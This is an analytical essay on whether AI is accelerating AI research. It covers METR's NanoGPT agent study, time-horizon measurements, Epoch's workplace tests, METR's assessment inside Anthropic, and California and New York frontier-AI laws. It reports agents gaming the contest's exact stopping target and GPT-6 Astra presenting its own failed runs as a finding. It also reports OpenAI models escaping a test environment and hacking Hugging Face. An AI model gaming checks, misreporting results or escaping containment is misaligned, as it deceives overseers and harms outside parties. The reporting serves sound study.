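This is a rough number, since the uncertainty in the scaling factor alone would allow anything from about 11 to 26 hours. METR also left out the roughly 500 hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Returns usually diminish, but each 1% cut in training time took about the same effort while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR doubts that this would continue for much longer.

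METR then gave six AI models the code that set a record in March 2026 with a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent worked alone for up to five days, with access to 32 H100s and about $10,000 to spend on running itself and its experiments. Training times vary a little by chance, so METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, did not make training any faster. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have made it about 4% faster for $10,000.

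The agents did better on small budgets, because they found their easy gains early and then slowed down. METR calls the budget at which people catch up the "expenditure horizon". It depends heavily on how much a human improvement costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
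| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

In the top row, the agents are better value than people only for budgets up to about an hour of a researcher's pay. In the bottom row, they match people for most or all of the run. The study can therefore rank models fairly well, but determining how close they are to people would require better data on human effort.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes from the two strongest models and would have accepted about 70% of them. The acceptable changes accounted for 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and half of the gain from GPT-5.5. The best was a faster way of loading the training text, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step. But the maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 versions of the program, largely by rearranging a few settings. Some of the rejected changes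 worked only because the contest ends when the model reaches an exact target. One of them stopped updating part of the network when the model had almost reached that target.

This matters for Ball's 800 staff, because a lab wants improvements that carry over to much larger models. It also gives some idea of what his "army of automated junior researchers" would do without a brilliant researcher to lead it. They can easily try hundreds of variations, but most aren't very interesting. One of the human contestants told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

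METR concluded that agents working alone had so far made little difference to progress on NanoGPT. The test may have understated the agents' abilities, because METR's setup encouraged wasteful experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Some of the starting code also came from AI, so other agents may have already found the easiest improvements. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on this contest, which would inflate the results.

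METR also didn't test people working with agents, which is how labs mostly use them. The results are already dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and labs have released stronger models since. Agents went from no real improvement to a 1.5% improvement in under a year, so the newest ones could well do much better.

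### METR's longer and messier tasks

In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

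On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) on what publicly available models can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks earlier, covered the pace of research inside one lab. For the update, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main result, which is that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. A 40-hour week is already at the top of the range that Cotra thought likely for the end of 2026.

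Models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, and had its own researchers score the designs. This work is part of AI research, and no automatic check can tell a good design from a bad one. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. That is hard to reconcile with METR's rating of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

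METR is finding all this harder to measure, partly because its tests have too few tasks that new models can't solve. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR can estimate a model's time horizon properly only if some tasks are too hard for the model. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and Cotra put the confidence interval for its horizon at 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks help, but few people have weeks to spend on a test, so METR more often has to guess how long these tasks would take a person.

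In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. The trend would also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

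The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying a model's time horizon by a given factor does not always represent the same amount of progress. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with far less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. This affects the early part of METR's trend more than the recent part, since models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago.

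A bigger problem is that success on METR's original tasks may not carry over to a lab's daily work. Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on the tasks its employees gave them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He calculated that horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. These ratios are rough because the METR figures are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured directly. But if the gap is anywhere near that size, a week-long horizon doesn't mean that a lab can hand over a week of ordinary research.

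Labs can train models intensively on work that a computer can check, so progress may be fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on harder-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

To avoid artificial tasks, Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. The models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves. Epoch graded their work against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the job over to the model. In an earlier, smaller test, Epoch's Anson Ho found that AI failed all of his own tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

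In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, at 65% each. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so these scores do not mean they were 65% of the way to automating the work. Every submission would have needed revision or been discarded. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 plenty of examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

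Epoch repeated the test in November with six recent models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put GPT-6.2 Astra at 65% again and Claude Fable 5.2 at 82%. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's capabilities index, so the index doesn't reflect the large difference in the quality of their work. Two Claude models also did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

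The failure on every task sounds worse than it is. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that job. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The test also sets a high bar, since a draft that meets 82% of the requirements could save an employee a lot of time and still fail. The test measures whether an employee can leave the work to the model, which was still not possible in November.

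### What has improved since February

Ball described the models as highly competent but "not yet geniuses", which was about right for programming with a clear goal but too generous for research as a whole.

One of the two weaknesses that Ball conceded, trouble with long experiments, has shrunk a good deal. Models can now finish some week-long tasks, and METR's agents managed their own NanoGPT experiments for up to five days, although METR's software had to prompt them to continue because agents often declare a job finished too early. Models are worse at noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models but didn't allow them enough tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher checking the results would probably catch the mistake, but an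 agent running a series of experiments alone could spend days following up the false finding.

Good hypotheses are still scarce. Models in the October test could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In November they mostly reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. A lab can't easily solve this by having agents generate thousands of ideas and choose the best, because the models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

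## Whether progress has sped up: public indicators and METR's assessment inside Anthropic

If automation is speeding up the labs, their models should be improving faster than before. Ball predicted in February that 2026 would be the fastest year of AI progress yet, and thought that even a conservative scenario could bring noticeably better models every one to two months. There is now enough evidence to check both ideas, but the most informative evidence comes from inside Anthropic, and outsiders can't see most of it.

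### How often new models came out

OpenAI released at least five main models between early February and mid-November 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. Anthropic released at least eight: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Some of Anthropic's belong to parallel lines, with Opus as the cheaper one, so the average gap depends on which models one counts:

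| Models counted | Releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main models | 5 | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic's main models | 8 | 1.3 months |
| Anthropic's top line only (Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable) | 5 | 2.3 months |

These are minimum counts, so the true gaps may be shorter. Ball wrote that releases usually came three or four months apart once reasoning models arrived, so they have become more frequent. But the gap has shrunk to his figure of one to two months only if Opus and Fable count as one series. The gaps were also uneven. METR published its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

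Release dates are a weak measure of progress, because a company can split the same improvement into four releases or eight. GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, barely beat its predecessor at solving software problems. Ball predicted noticeably better models, so checking his prediction requires looking at what the models can do.

### Whether test scores have risen faster

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of AI capability. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked which best predicted the later ones. The curves ranged from a straight line, meaning a constant pace, to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date.

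Progress on Epoch's own capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests had sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines fitted all three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

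The fourth measure used WeirdML, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and showed no acceleration. This may be because labs have not concentrated their training on work under such tight limits, or because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

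This supports Ball's choice of reasoning models as his example of a step-change. It also shows that progress can speed up sharply without automated research, since the change came from new training methods and letting models do more computation before answering. But an analysis from April provides little evidence about 2026.

Time horizons give a more recent comparison. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's update of its tests for 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The November figures from Kinniment and colleagues imply the same 10x pace, so growth in time horizons has not slowed as predicted, but it has not sped up further either. Measured by hours added to the time horizon, 2026 would still be a record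 year, because going from 4 hours to 40 adds more than going from 24 minutes to 4 hours.

Public tests also don't cover models that a lab uses but has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that ability jumped with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept rising at its old rate. Ruling that out requires the company's internal results.

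### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had access to such results between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic invited the group while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI.

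METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared its own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

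*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

The records included the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. This date is more useful than the public release date for studying automated research, because a model can help build its successor as soon as staff have it. Using these dates also let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as released ones.

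METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

### How METR measured the pace

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index like this has to combine tests of different difficulty, even though few models have taken all of them. Epoch's mathematics index, which works on the same principle, treats the chance that a model answers a question correctly as:

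chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The constant *a* sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results together, so two models can have comparable scores even if they took different tests.

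On this index, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

The estimate is more sensitive to assumptions about how difficulty varies within a test. Under the formula above, going from 80% to 90% on a set of equally hard questions takes twice as much extra ability as going from 50% to 60%. If the last questions on a test aren't that much harder, the formula overstates the ability of strong models. Many of Anthropic's tests are close to saturated, meaning recent models get nearly everything right, so the choice of formula matters most for the models that show the acceleration. With alternative choices, METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally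 well.

All of these estimates are above 1, so Anthropic sped up under every assumption METR tried, though a speedup of 1.1 would be hard to notice. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

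Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. They based this conclusion partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. The earlier period it used for comparison includes March 2024, before Anthropic had released a reasoning model. If reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, as Epoch found, some of the difference could come from comparing a period with only reasoning models to one that also had non-reasoning models. However, the one-off jump that came with reasoning models makes the earlier period look faster, and so makes the acceleration look smaller.

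### A lasting change or one big jump

Claude Mythos Preview was a much larger advance than Anthropic's usual releases. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter analysis of the model, suggests that Anthropic may simply have trained it with more compute than the trend predicts. If so, progress could slow again once compute returns to the trend.

METR's private data were most useful here. METR had seen Anthropic's training compute and was confident that faster compute growth did not explain the acceleration. The unreleased models also made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from roughly 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

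Progress could have both jumped once and stayed faster afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. A large jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the points quite well. This is an informal reading of one graph, but it shows that a one-off gain at Mythos doesn't explain the data without a faster trend afterwards.

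### What METR attributed to AI

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and the contributions are additive, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times the old rate.

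Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". So METR was mostly measuring how much faster people worked with AI, much as Ball described.

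Doubling the overall pace in this way requires much more than doubling researchers' output. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, which is only roughly true, doubling its pace means squaring the yearly growth in effective compute. That growth is normally about 18x, as estimated earlier, so it would have to reach 324x. If hardware growth stays at 4.5x, better methods have to supply the other 72x, well above the 40x that Ball gave as his extreme case.

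Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Because researchers also need compute to test their ideas, she estimates their labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. She raises this to perhaps tenfold because a lab that progresses faster uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

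In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra thinks this fits her estimate surprisingly well. METR was right to treat the polls as very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji reactions. Greenblatt had cut the staff's earlier figure from 4x to 1.6x, and the same proportional correction would cut 12x to about 5x, near the bottom of Cotra's range.

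*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw nothing that would obviously stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This is harder to accept than the finding about past scores. Some researchers expect a shortage of chips for experiments to hold back automated research, but that shortage might not appear until agents produce more ideas than the chips can test. METR had information about possible bottlenecks that could answer this concern, but Anthropic redacted the details.

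### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

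Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since any competitor could use a method that improves training, but the company was also choosing what the public could learn about its own risks.

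The redactions affect some findings more than others. METR published the index results, and outsiders such as dprkay have already tested other interpretations of them. Readers have little evidence beyond METR's judgement for AI's 80% share and the lack of visible bottlenecks. METR says they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. The 80% figure is therefore a judgment rather than a measurement, and other experts with the same files might have reached a different share. METR's expertise and broad access are still good reasons to take its conclusions seriously.

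METR also depends on the labs for access, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and it disclosed the withdrawal.

### Whether research compute explains part of it

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a lab also uses compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 28 November 2026) argues that METR credited AI with progress that came partly from running more experiments.

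Tadepalli starts from the familiar formula in which research labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, and the lab has a strong reason to double its research compute as well. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, and on a logarithmic scale labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli then applies this split to METR's 80%:

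| Source of the acceleration | METR | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| AI help | 80% | 44% |
| Extra research compute | not separated | 36% |
| Other factors | 20% | 20% |

These percentages come from a model of what Anthropic should have done, not from records of its spending. Some of METR's interviews support the idea. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, one researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" to see what worked. Another said they were limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code.

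One objection is that research compute is expensive. Anthropic would have to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, and each additional chip might cost more than the last. Tadepalli accepts this but calculates that AI help would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic may also have been unable to move its chips quickly enough. In that case, AI help would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the model's recommended increase, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe after a year.

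The two sides may also be answering different questions. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity, the lab doubles its research compute, and the pace of research doubles. The formula supports several answers about AI's share of that gain:

| Question | Share due to AI |
|---|---|
| How much faster would the lab have become with AI but no extra compute? | 46% |
| How should the gain be split on a logarithmic scale? | 55% |
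| How much of the gain would the lab lose if AI vanished and the compute stayed? | 63% |
| What if the lab bought the extra compute only because AI made it useful? | 100% |

Tadepalli suggests, as a charitable reading, that METR used the last of these. That would be a reasonable way to measure AI's overall effect, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how capable the agents are. A lab that triples both inputs can triple the pace of its research with only a threefold gain in productivity, while the same speed-up with compute fixed would require a gain of more than sevenfold.

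Data on how Anthropic's research compute has grown would settle much of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents, and it includes a first snapshot of all three. Regular figures would let outsiders test Tadepalli's assumption that research compute kept up with AI help.

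### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has an early-warning threshold for automated research. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

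Anthropic's statements have moved towards this threshold over the year. In the spring, as METR noted, Anthropic described the overall gain from Mythos Preview as "well short of" twofold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction because its best tests had saturated.

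The private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called an acceleration above two "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

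On the same day as its assessment, METR published a separate review of this part of the risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This was more favourable than its May review of the previous risk report, in which METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. In that review, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey and for not considering that research might accelerate substantially before full automation.

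In the first week of November, Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The wording alone is not strong evidence, because companies have legal reasons to include possible risks in such filings, and an AI company may benefit from sounding close to a breakthrough. But it is consistent with the private estimate from August.

Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is reasonable, especially since the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. But METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest stretch was 20% quicker than that average, METR's ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Tadepalli's objection also matters, because the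 policy distinguishes automation from growth in other inputs, which could include extra research compute.

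## What the law required, and why Ball opposed safety standards

When Ball published Part II, the labs set almost all the limits on their own automated research and judged whether they had crossed them. Anthropic, for example, wrote the warning threshold that it may have crossed, and it judges whether it has. In Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that Americans mostly rely on "faith in the frontier labs". No binding safety or security standards applied to frontier models, and no cybersecurity rules applied to the labs or their data centres. No law required a lab to test or explain an AI system that another AI system had engineered, and none specifically limited what a lab could do with the results of recursive self-improvement.

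Ball thought these gaps mattered but opposed filling them with government standards for the time being. He called trusting the labs "the best option on the table", as long as the trust wasn't blind.

### The case for regulating late

Ball doubts that officials could design any of these standards well, and thinks trying would probably make the labs' practices worse. He doesn't explain how, but a lab that has to satisfy an outdated test could easily neglect a newer danger. He also expects advanced AI to make new kinds of standards possible, and thinks people may want different ones once they understand AI better.

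He made the case at greater length in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. His main worry is that early rules are hard to undo and shape everything that follows. His example is continual learning. A model might learn new skills by keeping a huge amount of text in view while it works, in which case people would still be using the model that the lab had tested. Or it might permanently update its own weights, and so keep changing after the tests. A law written for one of these methods could be a bad fit for the other.

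Ball also fears that an agency set up to prevent catastrophes could end up protecting jobs instead. He expects teachers' unions, actors and therapists to use every power the government has to fight the use of AI in their fields. This concern would count against a government regulator even if everyone knew where AI was heading.

He does support acting early when the problem is well defined. For example, quantum computers will be able to break current encryption, so the US government has already set standards for replacing it. He has also changed his mind in response to new evidence. He opposed SB 1047, the 2024 California bill, partly because he thought its liability rules were premature. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and the speed of progress helped persuade him to support the milder SB 53 a year later.

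The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a government that waits until the last moment may act too late, because rules and institutions take time to build. He added that passing a law early lets officials see how it works and improve it, and that AI may always be changing too fast for anyone to get a clear view. Ball replied that democratic governments are meant to react to events. He said he might bet his own money on a vision of the future he was 60% or 70% sure of, but he wanted more confidence than that before recommending policies that affect many people.

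Wiblin's point about timing is especially strong for automated research. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months later. In Ball's slowest scenario in Part II, a lab could release between nine and 18 noticeably better models in that time. In his fastest, superintelligence could arrive before the law takes effect. When he spoke to Wiblin, Ball thought scarce chips, a shortage of big ideas and diminishing returns would slow automated research, which made waiting look safer. By February his forecast had become more dramatic, but his case against standards had hardly changed.

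### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

In Part II, Ball credits two state laws with starting to make the labs' disclosures compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, having vetoed SB 1047 the year before. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and, after Ball published his essay, an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act closely follows California's law.

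Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws are about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

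- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The main duties and penalties, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, are:

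| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly and justify material changes within 30 days | The same, but the framework must go into detail |
| Risk from internal use | Send summaries of any assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab chooses | Send them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule |
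| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Tell the authorities within 24 hours | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the lab defines dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. With each new model, a large lab must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators took part. But neither law sets an acceptable level of risk or requires any particular safeguard.

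The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a lab that just meets the law's $500 million threshold. A late amendment cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

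### How the laws reach research inside a lab

Ball notes that both laws cover risks from a lab's "internal use" of its models and refer to "loss of control". He reads this as a vague but clear reference to the dangers of automated research. Covering internal use matters because a model can help build its successor long before the public can use it.

Neither law defines internal use, but both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so internal use presumably means anything a lab does with a model in-house, including research. A lab must publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model. For a model it doesn't deploy, the lab must explain in its framework how it reviews the risks before using the model "extensively internally", and how it deals with risks such as the model getting around human oversight. It then sends the state its confidential summaries.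 Another late amendment to SB 53 removed these internal assessments from the public disclosure rules.

These provisions could cover an unreleased agent that debugs training runs. They might not cover a partly trained version whose training hasn't yet used 10^26 operations, even though OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve later ones. The laws also don't say how much use counts as "extensive". They require labs to report on catastrophic risk but not on automation itself, so a lab could hand most of its research to agents without telling the state, unless it linked the change to one of the listed dangers in its own assessment.

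The threshold for reporting a loss of control is high. A lab must report one only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. It must also report a model that deceives the lab to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the incident met SB 53's reporting threshold. An escape alone does not meet that threshold, though most people would call this one a loss of control.

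The following month OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The company had previously opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Ball could cite the episode as evidence that legislators are bad at predicting which incidents will matter. But it also supports Wiblin's position, because California found the weakness within eight months of the law taking effect, through an incident far less severe than the catastrophes the law describes.

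### Two criticisms of the laws

Ball discusses two criticisms of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, one of which is that they let the labs choose their own safeguards. He replies that nobody knows what the best safeguards are, and that technologists will probably work them out before officials do, so the flexibility is partly a strength. His reply is persuasive for technical details, because models have already outgrown many of the tests that METR and Anthropic relied on, and a law that named those tests would now need rewriting.

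But a law can set a requirement without specifying how to meet it. For instance, it could require labs to test every model that other models helped to engineer, and let experts choose the tests. The lack of such a requirement is one of the gaps Ball lists, and his doubts about officials' technical judgement are a much weaker argument against a rule of this kind. SB 53 also addresses the worry that rules become outdated by requiring a state department to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027, although the department can only recommend changes and the legislature would still have to act on them.

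Letting labs write their own rules also gives them a reason to promise little. A lab risks a fine if it breaks a precise commitment, but it has room to argue that it kept a vague one. Checking compliance won't help much if the lab has committed to very little.

The other criticism is that nobody checks whether labs follow their frameworks. Ball accepts this, and thinks it matters more because the laws are so flexible. If a lab writes its own rules, the main thing the state can insist on is that it follows them. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, makes the same criticism in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), and expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

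Whistleblowers are probably the best of these, because they can see what happens inside the lab. SB 53 bans labs from retaliating against employees who report violations, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large labs must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. An engineer who directs research agents might not qualify, and legislators removed contractors from the protection late in the process.

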